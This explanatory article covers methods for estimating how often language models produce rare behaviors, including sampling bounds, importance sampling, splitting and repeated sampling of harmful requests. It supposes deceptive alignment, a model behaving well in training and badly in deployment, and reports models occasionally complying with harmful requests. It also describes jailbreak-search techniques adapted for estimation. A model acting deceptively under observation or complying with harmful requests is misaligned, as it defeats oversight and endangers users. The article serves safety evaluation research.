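# Estimating the probability of language model behaviors too rare to sample

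## Why rare behavior cannot simply be counted

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write a response, a computer draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response ends. The same question can therefore get different responses, some of them extremely unlikely but still possible. A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still comply once in a hundred thousand attempts. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, and a test of that size will almost never turn up a behavior that happens once in a million queries.

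Researchers in other fields have long estimated the rates of rare events such as aircraft accidents, factory faults and uncommon diseases. Similar work on language models is recent. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) posed the problem for small models, where estimates can still be checked by brute force. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extended it to commercial systems. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applied methods that physicists use to study improbable molecular events.

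### The problem in four parts

Wu and Hilton call the task low probability estimation. Given a model, an input distribution, and a rule that recognizes the target behavior, the task is to estimate the probability that the model's output satisfies the rule when the input is drawn from that distribution.

"The model" means one particular set of trained parameters together with the settings for drawing tokens. An estimate no longer applies after retraining or a change to those settings. The model computes activations, which are long vectors of numbers, as it turns a query into an output. Some methods try to estimate the probability from activations instead of outputs, because every query produces activations whether or not the behavior appears.

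The input distribution assigns a probability to every query that might arrive. It is easy to leave out, but a behavior's probability has no meaning without it. Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot, and the target behavior is a response that tells a patient to stop taking a prescribed drug. If one query in ten thousand concerns stopping a drug, and one in a hundred of those gets the bad advice, the behavior has probability one in a million over all queries and one in a hundred over the queries that matter most. Both figures are correct because they use different input distributions. Researchers have mostly used artificial distributions. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, for instance from English words or hexadecimal characters, while Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each dangerous substance they studied.

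A query here includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text. These instructions, and sometimes the conversation itself, can give the model's outputs a character, which many researchers call a "persona". A character is a stable pattern of traits and aims that appears in some contexts but not others. For one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts with different jobs and personalities. A behavior may occur almost only under one character, in which case its overall probability depends on how often that character comes up.

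The rule has to give a yes or no for any output, and can be as simple as a keyword search. For less precisely defined behaviors, researchers use a judge, which is a classifier or second language model that labels each output. Wu and Hilton give the example of "writes buggy code", where GPT-4 is asked whether the code contains bugs and the behavior counts as present if the reply ends in YES. This makes the event well defined, but the judge also makes errors, which matter more the rarer the behavior is.

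### Which query arrives, and which response comes back

Two random draws determine whether the target behavior occurs. The first picks a query from the input distribution, and the second picks one of the model's possible responses to that query. The elicitation probability p(x), a term from Jones and colleagues, is the probability that a fixed query x produces the target behavior. The overall probability P is the average of p(x) over the input distribution.

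Researchers often make the problem manageable by removing one of the two sources of randomness. Wu and Hilton set the temperature, which controls how random the draws are, to zero, so the computer always picks the most likely token. Every p(x) is then 0 or 1, and only the query is random. Dorman and colleagues instead fix the prompt and study the rare responses to it. Jones and colleagues let both the query and the response vary randomly.

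Very different models can have the same overall probability P of producing the behavior on a random query. Suppose that in one model every query has an elicitation probability of one in a million, while in a second model, one query in a million produces the behavior every time and the rest never do. P is 10⁻⁶ for both. A tester who sends fresh random queries and reads one response to each can't tell the models apart, because the chance of a hit on each trial is the same. But a user who happens on a triggering query in the second model can repeat it to get the behavior whenever they like, and the developer has a specific fault to look for. The first model has no such fault, because every query is equally likely to produce the behavior.

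When dangerous behavior depends on a rare trigger, the number of queries is a better measure of a test's size than the number of responses. A developer who draws 100 responses to each of 1,000 queries has 100,000 responses, but the extra responses to each query add almost nothing because they don't test any new potential triggers.

### What counting costs

The obvious way to estimate P is naive sampling, which means drawing n queries from the input distribution, taking one response to each, and dividing the number of hits by n. The estimate is correct on average, but when P is small, a single test can be misleading.

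The most common result of testing for a rare behavior is no hits at all. If the n trials are independent and each produces the behavior with probability P, the chance of this result is (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the usual 95 percent upper bound on P. For small P, the natural logarithm of 1 − P is about −P, and that of 0.05 is about −3.0, so the bound is about 3/n. A run of 1,000 queries without a hit therefore rules out only probabilities above about 0.3 percent. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million queries without a hit.

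The 3/n figure is only an upper bound, so the true probability could be just under it or smaller by any factor. Wu and Hilton give the example of probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰. When both are far below 1/n, the count is almost always zero in either case, so a tester cannot tell from it which probability is correct.

Estimating P takes more samples than bounding it. The number of hits in n responses has mean nP and, for small P, a standard deviation of about √(nP), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(nP). A relative error of 10 percent requires an expected 100 hits, so n = 100/P, or 100 million responses when P = 10⁻⁶. Ten expected hits are enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate, with a relative error of about 32 percent, but that still takes ten million responses.

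Counting is unreliable even when a test is large enough that the expected number of events is one. If a behavior has probability P = 10⁻⁶ per query, a test of one million queries has a 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent, chance of producing at least one event. About 26 percent of such tests produce two or more events, and about 37 percent produce none, so more than a third of testers would report a clean result. A tester who saw exactly one event still could not estimate P precisely, since one event in a million queries is compatible, at the 95 percent level, with anything from about 0.025 to 5.6 per million.

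For a large company, generating 100 million responses may be less prohibitive than it sounds. OpenAI has said that its API, through which other companies' software calls its models, processes more than 15 billion tokens a minute. At 500 tokens each, 100 million responses come to 50 billion tokens, or a little over three minutes of that traffic. But this gives an estimate for only one behavior in one version of one model, and something must also judge every response. For P = 10⁻⁹, the same precision takes 100 billion responses, or about 55 hours of the entire traffic. Outside the largest companies, even 100 million responses are infeasible for most commercial models.

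Researchers can use brute force to get known answers against which to check more sophisticated methods. Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, through transformers of one, two and four layers, which are tiny by commercial standards. They picked out single-token outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ model calls, about 65,000. With that budget, naive sampling has about a 0.7 percent chance of finding an output of probability 10⁻⁷ at least once. Even the reference values are rough for the rarest outputs, because 4.3 billion samples yield only about four hits at a probability of 10⁻⁹, which implies a relative error of nearly 50 percent.

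### Four measures of risk

P is an average, which can obscure what a developer wants to know. Jones and colleagues define three further quantities using the elicitation probability p(x). Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries. Behavior frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set threshold. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n queries, each answered once, produces the behavior. It equals 1 − ∏(1 − p(x)), where the product is over the n queries.

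Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot receives ten queries. The elicitation probability of the bad advice is 0.30 for one query, 0.10 for another, 0.02 for each of three more, and 0.001 for each of the remaining five.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability | one number for each query | 0.001 to 0.30 |
| Worst-query risk | largest of the ten | 0.30 |
| Behavior frequency, threshold 0.5 | 0 of 10 queries | 0 |
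| Behavior frequency, threshold 0.05 | 2 of 10 queries | 0.20 |
| Aggregate risk | 1 − 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.98³ × 0.999⁵ | 0.41 |

The average elicitation probability is 0.0465. A developer who counts only queries that produce the behavior more than half the time would report a frequency of zero, yet there is a 41 percent chance that at least one patient gets the bad advice in these ten exchanges. If the same ten queries arrive a second time, aggregate risk rises to 65 percent, while worst-query risk and behavior frequency do not change.

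If the same average is spread evenly, each query has an elicitation probability of 0.0465. Worst-query risk then falls from 0.30 to 0.0465, and the frequency at a threshold of 0.05 drops to zero, but aggregate risk falls only from 41 to 38 percent. The gap between aggregate risk and the other two measures widens with scale. With a million queries at 10⁻⁶ each, worst-query risk is 10⁻⁶ and no query crosses any sensible threshold, yet aggregate risk is the 63 percent calculated earlier. In their tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues also found that aggregate risk could be high although no individual query had a high elicitation probability.

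Which measure to use depends on the harm. Aggregate risk is the natural choice for an event that must not happen even once. Worst-query risk is useful when an attacker can try many phrasings and reuse the best one. Behavior frequency is useful when a developer wants to know how many queries routinely produce the behavior. It changes with the threshold, so a frequency reported without its threshold is hard to interpret.

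These risk measures all depend on elicitation probabilities, which are also hard to estimate by counting. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 responses to each query. By the 3/n rule, a query with no hits in 100 responses could still have an elicitation probability of almost 3 percent. In most of their experiments, they avoided sampling by choosing one exact output and calculating its probability from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single pass through the model. However, this measures only one wording of the harmful answer. Worst-query risk and aggregate risk also vary with which n queries happen to arrive, so even a perfect method could not predict them exactly. Estimating risk for more queries than anyone has tested requires forecasting the tail, the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

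### A found example is not a frequency

Much safety testing relies on search instead of sampling. In red-teaming, people or programs look for a query that makes the model misbehave. Finding one proves that the behavior is possible but gives little information about how often it occurs. If the query is x, we know only that P is at least the probability of x under the input distribution multiplied by p(x), and this lower bound can be extremely small. Some automated searches produce strings of tokens that nobody would type. If queries consisted of 20 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, any particular string would have a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. P could still be substantial if enough other strings also cause the behavior, but one example does not show how many do.

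Jones and colleagues object that testing a model by optimization can find cases too rare ever to come up in practice. The search can also miss the behavior because it covers the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before reaching the best one, and a developer may then take the unsuccessful search as evidence of safety. A frequency estimate instead measures how often the behavior occurs, but it holds only for the input distribution on which it is based.

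A found example is still important. If the finder publishes it, other people can paste it in, and a query that had almost no chance of appearing last week may arrive thousands of times this week. When someone is searching for a failure on purpose, what matters is whether one exists, but frequency is the better guide for ordinary use, where nobody is looking for it.

### Why a one-in-a-billion event can matter

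Tiny probabilities matter partly because language models receive so many queries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the best public count, based on OpenAI's own records. Users on consumer plans sent an average of 2,627 million messages a day in the week to June 26, 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. At that volume, a behavior with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per message would occur about 2,600 times a day, and one with a probability of 10⁻⁹ two to three times a day. A test of 1,000 queries that never produced the behavior could not rule out a probability as high as 0.3 percent, which would mean nearly eight million occurrences a day.

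The true volume is probably larger now, because the count is more than a year old and excludes business plans and the API. Chatterji and colleagues put the number of weekly users at 700 million in July 2025; in August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that more than one billion people were using ChatGPT. Some behaviors can occur only in response to certain messages. If only one message in ten thousand concerns dangerous chemicals, the relevant volume is about 260,000 a day, and the developer needs the probability of the behavior for those messages.

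The other reason is distribution shift, a difference between the queries used in testing and those the model receives in deployment. Unlike an increase in the number of queries, a shift changes P itself. Suppose only one kind of query produces the behavior, and does so half the time. If it makes up one in a million test queries, P is 5 × 10⁻⁷. If its share grows to one in a thousand in deployment, P rises a thousandfold even though the model hasn't changed. The 3/n bound from the original test no longer applies, because it was derived for the old mix of queries.

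The mix of queries a model receives changes even when no one is trying to break the model. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as at the start, and more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. OpenAI also reports that people over 35 increased their share of messages in France and Czechia by more than ten percentage points within a year. These changes make it doubtful that queries collected last year still represent what users send, though they do not show that any harmful behavior has become more common. Jones and colleagues assume for their forecasts that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small beta test, but concede that this does not account for changes over time or for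 adversaries who adapt their queries to the model.

Wu and Hilton consider a harder case, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and badly once its inputs show that it is in real use. Sampling from the training distribution would never reveal such a model. They suggest constructing an input distribution wide enough to give at least some weight to anything the model might meet in deployment, and estimating the probability of a catastrophic output under that distribution. If realistic deployment inputs had a total weight of only 10⁻⁸, a model that failed on every one of them would have a probability of catastrophic output of about 10⁻⁸, which the developer would have to distinguish from zero. Naive sampling would take about 300 million queries for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The rule for what counts as catastrophic would also have to be strict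 enough that no model could satisfy it by accident, since at these probabilities a few harmless outputs counted by mistake could outnumber the real failures.

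## Searching over inputs and correcting for the search

Naive sampling uses nearly all its queries on inputs that never produce the target behavior. Importance sampling instead draws queries from a proposal distribution under which the behavior is common, and multiplies each hit by a weight that corrects for the change in distribution.

In the pharmacy chatbot example, one query in ten thousand concerns stopping a drug, and one in a hundred of those gets the bad advice. A tester could build a test set in which half the queries concern stopping a drug. Such queries are then 5,000 times as common as in real use, so each hit among them counts as 1/5,000 of a hit. One test query in 200 produces the bad advice, and 1/200 × 1/5,000 gives the correct probability of one in a million. About 20,000 test queries would yield the 100 hits needed for a relative error of 10 percent, whereas naive sampling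 would need 100 million.

### The identity behind the weight

In writing on importance sampling, p(x) usually stands for the probability of drawing query x from the input distribution, not for the elicitation probability, and q(x) stands for its probability under the proposal. Let h(x) be 1 if x produces the behavior and 0 if it does not. (If responses are random, h(x) is the elicitation probability.) Then

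P = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

where both sums run over all possible queries. The first sum is the average of h(x) over the input distribution. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves its value unchanged but makes it an average over the proposal. A tester can therefore draw n queries from q, add up the weights p(x)/q(x) of those that produce the behavior, and divide by n. The result is correct on average for any proposal that gives some probability to every query that could both arrive and produce the behavior.

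The proposal affects how widely the estimates scatter around P. If h(x) is always 0 or 1, the variance of a single draw is Σ p(x)² h(x)/q(x) − P². The variance is large when some query that produces the behavior is much rarer under the proposal than under the input distribution, because such a query is seldom drawn but has a very large weight when it is.

The ideal proposal is q(x) = p(x) h(x)/P, the input distribution restricted to queries that produce the behavior. Every draw would be a hit with weight P, so one sample would give the answer with no error. But the formula contains P, which the tester is trying to find. The tester could draw from the input distribution and keep only the hits, but that is naive sampling. They could also find one hit and take a random walk from it to others, but they still wouldn't know the weight. Researchers therefore look for a proposal that resembles the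 ideal one and has weights they can calculate.

### A precise answer that is eleven times too low

Suppose a model produces the behavior exactly when three particular tokens fill three particular positions in the query. Each token has probability 0.01 at its position, independently of the others, so P = 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶. A tester who suspects these tokens builds a proposal that raises each probability to 0.5 and leaves the rest of the query unchanged. On average, one sample in eight now produces the behavior. Each of these hits has weight (0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶, so the expected estimate is one eighth of that, or 10⁻⁶, which equals P. With 1,000 samples, the tester expects 125 hits and a relative error of about 8 percent. Naive sampling would need about 140 million queries to match that error. Raising each token's probability to 0.9 would cut the error to about 2 percent, so a narrower proposal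 seems better.

Now suppose the model also produces the behavior whenever a fourth position holds a certain token of probability 10⁻⁵. The true P is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The proposal does not favor this token, so it still appears only once in 100,000 samples. In 99 percent of tests with 1,000 samples, the tester never sees it and gets an estimate near 10⁻⁶, which has an apparent error of 8 percent but is eleven times too low.

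The method is still correct on average, because a few tests produce estimates that are far too high. If the hidden route appears in a query with none of the three favored tokens, its weight is (0.99/0.5)³, or about 7.8, nearly a million times the weight of an ordinary hit. This happens in about one test in 800, and the estimate is then about 0.008, some 700 times the true value. With these outliers included, the true relative error is about 2,500 percent, compared with 950 percent for naive sampling with the same 1,000 samples. But the tester calculates the apparent error from the samples drawn, which almost never include the hidden route.

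The standard check is that the weights of all samples, hits and misses together, average about 1. It does not help here, because their average would nearly always fall between 0.84 and 1.16. Drawing half the samples from the input distribution and half from the proposal caps every weight at 2. This prevents the absurdly high estimates, but the hidden route remains just as hard to find.

An importance sampling estimate is more trustworthy as a lower bound than as an upper bound. Because the estimate is never negative and is correct on average, it has at most a 5 percent chance of being 20 or more times the true value. Dividing it by 20 therefore gives a 95 percent lower bound on P, however bad the proposal is, so a high estimate is good evidence that the behavior is at least fairly common. No similar rule gives an upper bound, and a low estimate may only mean that the search missed the inputs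 that produce the behavior.

A proposal can also waste samples by changing token probabilities at positions that don't affect the behavior, so a good search has to change the positions that matter and leave the others mostly alone. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 at one irrelevant position roughly doubles the number of samples needed. Doing so at 30 irrelevant positions multiplies the number by about 600 million.

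### Two searches guided by gradients

Wu and Hilton automated the search for a proposal. Their target behavior is outputting a single token, which the model does when that token has the highest logit. A logit is the score a model assigns to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The target's logit varies between inputs even when the model outputs something else, so a search can use it to measure progress. Both of their methods also use this logit's gradient, which estimates how much the logit would change if a different token were at a given position.

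Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the token probabilities separately at each position. Let pᵢ(v) be the original probability of token v at position i, and let the score sᵢ(v) be the average gradient for putting v there. ITGIS makes the new probability proportional to pᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T). A smaller T makes the proposal favor high-scoring tokens more strongly. T is also called a temperature, but it is unrelated to the temperature that controls the model's responses. If one token's score is 2 points above another's, its probability relative to the other token's rises by a factor of about 7 at T = 1, but only 1.5 at T = 5.

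The scores are averages over inputs from the proposal, which itself depends on the scores. ITGIS deals with this circularity by alternating between the two:

1. Set all scores to zero, so that the proposal is the same as the input distribution.
2. Draw a batch of 256 inputs from the current proposal and calculate an importance sampling estimate from them.
3. Average the gradients over the batch and combine them with those of earlier batches, giving each batch 0.9 times the influence of the one after it.
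4. Use the combined scores to build the next proposal, and return to step 2.

The first batch uses naive sampling, and later batches concentrate on inputs that raise the target's logit. Each batch's proposal distribution depends only on earlier batches, so every estimate remains correct on average. The final answer is the average of the estimates from all 256 batches.

ITGIS samples each token independently, so it cannot represent interactions between tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. ITGIS can make one particular token likely in both positions, but it cannot favor matching pairs in general. It then rarely samples the other matching pairs, even though they also make the logit high.

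Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead. Its proposal is proportional to p(x) · exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target token's logit on input x. Turning these products into probabilities would require summing them over every possible input, which is infeasible. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids this sum by using only the ratio of two inputs' products, in which the unknown total cancels.

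The algorithm takes a random walk through the space of inputs. At each step, it picks a random position and draws a replacement token, using the gradient to favor tokens that are likely to raise the logit. It then accepts or rejects the changed input by a rule that compares the old and new products and corrects for some moves being more likely to be proposed than their reversals. In the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to its probability under the proposal. Wu and Hilton adapted these moves from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a red-teaming method that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training. They note that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the weights can be calculated.

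The weights depend on the unknown total, which MHIS estimates from the same walk. Each visited input gets the value exp(−M(x)/T), which compensates for how strongly the proposal favored it. Combining the two calculations, the estimate of P is the sum of these values over the hits, divided by their sum over all visited inputs. If the walk visited only hits, this ratio would be 1 no matter how rare the behavior was, so T must be high enough for the walk to reach ordinary inputs too. A walk that changes one token at a time may also stay near the first hits it finds. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks side by side and discarded the first third of each, but all 32 could still miss the same route to the behavior.

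### How the two methods scored

Wu and Hilton's three small transformers were trained on web text and code and had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. For each model and each of eight input distributions, the researchers generally chose 256 target tokens at random from the rare outputs they had measured by brute force. They developed their methods on four of the distributions and tested them on the other four only after the methods were final, with similar results. MHIS used 1.5 times the budget of 2¹⁶ model calls because of the inputs it discards.

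They scored each estimate against the brute-force value with the Itakura–Saito loss. If P is the true probability and E the estimate, the loss is P/E − ln(P/E) − 1. Because it depends only on P/E, an error by a given factor counts the same at a probability of 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The much heavier penalty for underestimates is appropriate for safety work.

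The methods often returned estimates of zero, which would have an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton replaced each raw estimate E with aEᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss for each combination of method and input distribution. To guard against overfitting, they scored each token with a correction fitted to the other tokens. But fitting the correction requires the true probabilities of other equally rare outputs, which a developer would not have. The correction also removes consistent errors, so a method whose raw estimates were always 100 times too low would get a perfect score, since setting a to 100 would fix them all. The scores therefore measure how well the estimates track the true probabilities, not how far a developer could trust the raw estimates.

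Wu and Hilton also used known probabilities to choose the temperature. For each method, model and input distribution, they tried nine temperatures on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. This is less of a problem in practice, because a developer could measure behaviors that common with a few million naive samples.

These are the losses for the four-layer model. The "best constant" column gives the loss from guessing the same number for every token, which Wu and Hilton treat as the performance of naive sampling.

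| Inputs | Best constant | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal characters | 2.48 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| Capitalized word pieces from Python code | 2.49 | 2.09 | 2.30 |
| Python tokens ending with a colon | 2.93 | 2.13 | 1.17 |
| Python tokens starting with "if" | 2.65 | 1.84 | 0.93 |
| "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capitals | 2.60 | 2.05 | 1.30 |
| Random English words | 2.70 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
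| Random Spanish tokens | 2.64 | 1.66 | 2.19 |
| Word lists of the form "A for …, R for …" | 2.50 | 2.30 | 0.55 |
| Average | 2.62 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

MHIS did best on the word lists, where ITGIS was hardly better than a constant guess. Each list ends with a random letter followed by "for", so the likely next word may depend on matching that letter to an earlier entry. ITGIS cannot represent this kind of interaction, which may explain why it did worse. Neither method was much better than a constant guess on hexadecimal characters.

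Wu and Hilton also report squared errors in the logarithm of the probability, which are easier to interpret. On the four-layer model, these correspond to a typical error of about a factor of 5 for MHIS, 7 or 8 for ITGIS, and 14 for the best constant. Even after a correction that uses the true answers, MHIS gives little more than the probability's order of magnitude.

ITGIS got worse as the models grew. Its average loss rose from 1.37 with one layer to 1.70 with two and 1.92 with four. The corresponding losses for MHIS were 1.55, 1.65 and 1.48. Wu and Hilton suggest that ITGIS got worse because the output of a larger model is less like a sum of separate contributions from each token. That explanation fits the design of the two methods, but three tiny models are weak evidence about commercial ones. Both importance sampling methods had lower average losses than the activation extrapolation methods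 on the same test bed.

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that more advanced search methods, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have beaten both ITGIS and MHIS. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which did the research, did not try them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation. The results therefore compare the tested methods fairly but do not show the limits of importance sampling.

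A larger obstacle is that both methods search for inputs that produce a single token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that developers could filter out a single dangerous token, and that the behaviors people worry about usually involve long responses or actions in the outside world. A token's logit rises as the search gets closer, but a yes-or-no judgment of a whole response doesn't show how close the search is, so the search would need some other measure of progress. Both methods also need the model's gradients, which outsiders cannot get for most commercial models.

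### Breaking a rare event into common steps

Splitting needs neither gradients nor a proposal with known weights. Kahn and Harris described it in 1951 as a way of estimating particle transmission. It requires a score that shows how close an input comes to producing the behavior. If the behavior occurs when the score s reaches 0, a researcher chooses rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0 and writes

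P = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_{K−1})

A probability of 10⁻⁶ can thus become six steps of one in ten, each of which is easy to measure.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied splitting mainly to networks that classify images. Their version chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw a population of N inputs from the input distribution and score them all.
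2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth of the population reaches, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy by a random walk that preserves the input distribution but rejects any step that falls below the current level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the fractions that survived.

In the example with a probability of 10⁻⁶, a population of 1,000 would give a relative error of about 23 percent if every population consisted of independent samples. That takes roughly 6,000 scored inputs in the best case, while naive sampling would need more than 18 million for the same error. In practice, the method has to score more inputs than this, because the copies start out identical and need many steps of the random walk to become nearly independent. Webb and colleagues used up to 2,000 steps per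 copy at each level. The final population consists of inputs from the original distribution that all produce the behavior, so it approximates the ideal proposal from importance sampling.

One of their tests used a small network with six inputs that predicted whether two cars would collide. Researchers had specified 500 safety properties for it, and mathematical proofs had already established that the network could violate 172 of them and could never violate the other 328. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172 and none of the rest. Naive sampling with ten billion inputs missed eight of the rarest violations. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for naive sampling.

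The two methods agreed closely wherever naive sampling could measure a violation's probability accurately, down to about 3 × 10⁻⁷. For rarer violations, there was no accurate figure to check against, because the proofs showed only whether a violation was possible, not how likely it was. Webb and colleagues also found close agreement for image classifiers with up to about two million parameters, though inputs with more dimensions needed longer random walks.

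Splitting never finishes if the true probability is zero, because it keeps setting levels that come closer to 0 without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) in one experiment, and return zero. This result does not prove that the behavior is impossible, since the population may have moved toward inputs that score high but don't lead to any that produce the behavior.

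Webb and colleagues chose splitting partly because importance sampling works poorly when inputs have many dimensions. But splitting can also miss a hidden route. In the earlier example, suppose the score is the number of favored tokens present, except that any query containing the fourth token gets the maximum score. About 3 percent of queries that score at least two use the hidden route, so perfect sampling from these queries would reveal it. But a walk that redraws one token at a time has a one in 100,000 chance of drawing the fourth token each time it redraws that position. If no query in the starting population contains the fourth token, the walks may never find it, and the estimate again comes out near 10⁻⁶.

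### Splitting with black-box models

Adding a little noise to an image gives a similar image, but there is no obvious small change to a sentence that preserves a stated distribution over sentences. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by constructing an input distribution on which small changes are easy to make. Its method, RARETRAP, needs only the target model's responses, so it works on commercial models without access to their internals.

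RARETRAP begins with 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. A formula that stays fixed throughout the test turns them into 40 points in the space of vectors that a second language model, the surrogate, uses to represent tokens. The token nearest to each point fills one place in a 40-token prompt. Changing the numbers slightly may change a few tokens, so a random walk over the numbers becomes a random walk over prompts.

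Eshra and colleagues studied responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that are almost entirely repetition. Both waste computing power and have a natural score. For long responses, RARETRAP sends the model 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 that produced the longest responses, and starts a random walk from each to generate 900 more prompts. It rejects any move to a prompt whose response is shorter than the current cutoff.

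With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the cutoffs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the last population reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. This took 3,700 model calls. Naive sampling with the same number of calls would produce about one response of that length on average. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the estimate was 1.3 percent. Both models' responses to the same prompt varied randomly, so their estimates combine the chance of drawing a prompt with the chance of getting a long response to it.

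In 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, at least 20 of the first 200 prompts produced the behavior, so Eshra and colleagues counted those prompts instead of using splitting. For example, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts.

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with naive sampling in four settings. In each, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95 percent interval from naive sampling. They limit their claims of accuracy to the range of probabilities these comparisons covered. They also warn that ties can bias the estimates. Ties occur when different sets of 200 numbers give the same prompt, or when different prompts give responses of the same length. In one test with 100 starting numbers instead of 200, the cutoff stayed at 275 tokens for two successive levels, and they give no probability. RARETRAP has therefore been partly validated for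 moderately rare behaviors, but not for behaviors at the one-in-a-million level.

The prompts are short strings of characters from many writing systems, with no clear request, so they have little in common with real queries. Models often tried to decode them and then failed to stop. One response from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B included a statement that the model was confused and should stop, then continued for nearly 18,000 more tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts, which would be very unusual for ordinary traffic.

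The results also depend heavily on how the researchers construct the prompts. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced overlong responses to 54.5 percent of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, but to 0.93 percent when the surrogate was the small model Qwen3-0.6B. For Qwen3-14B with the same small surrogate, lengthening the prompts from 20 tokens to 80 lowered the estimate from about 1 percent to 0.09 percent. Because each surrogate defines a different input distribution, Eshra and colleagues present their figures as comparisons between models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use. The comparison held in one limited case, when they tested Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B with the same two surrogates. For each behavior, the same model had the higher probability with both surrogates.

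Importance weights cannot convert these figures into rates for real queries. The weight p(x)/q(x) corrects for the search only if the proposal covers the queries that matter, and RARETRAP's distribution gives almost no probability to ordinary sentences. Even a precise measurement of failures on garbled text therefore cannot show how often the model fails when someone asks about a prescription. It could help estimate how much corrupted text contributes to the overall probability, since people do sometimes paste such text into a chatbot. If one real message in a million resembled these prompts and 1 percent of those produced an endless response, they would contribute 10⁻⁸. But that calculation requires knowing how common such messages are and whether their garbling resembles the surrogate's.

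Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate language model to generate the inputs, much as Jones and colleagues generated their queries. The queries would read like ordinary text, and the model's probability for each one would supply the p(x) needed for the weights. The estimate would then depend on how well the generator matches real users. If the generator almost never writes a type of query that some users send, even a perfect estimate of P would mostly miss the behavior those queries cause.

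## Estimating how often one query yields a rare response

Once the query is fixed, only the response is random, so it no longer matters how well a test set matches what real users send. The quantity to estimate is that query's elicitation probability. This is in one respect easier than searching over queries, because anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can calculate the exact probability of any given response. Long responses make it difficult, because a response of 500 tokens comes from 500 random draws, and a proposal has to change the draws that determine whether the behavior occurs without disturbing the rest.

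### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one response per query. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, worded plainly, with no attempt to defeat a model's safety training. Five open-weight models each answered every request once at temperature zero (greedy decoding) and then 10,000 times with random sampling. A small language model judged each response on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

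| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few responses per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did. After about 1,000 responses per request, the order reversed.

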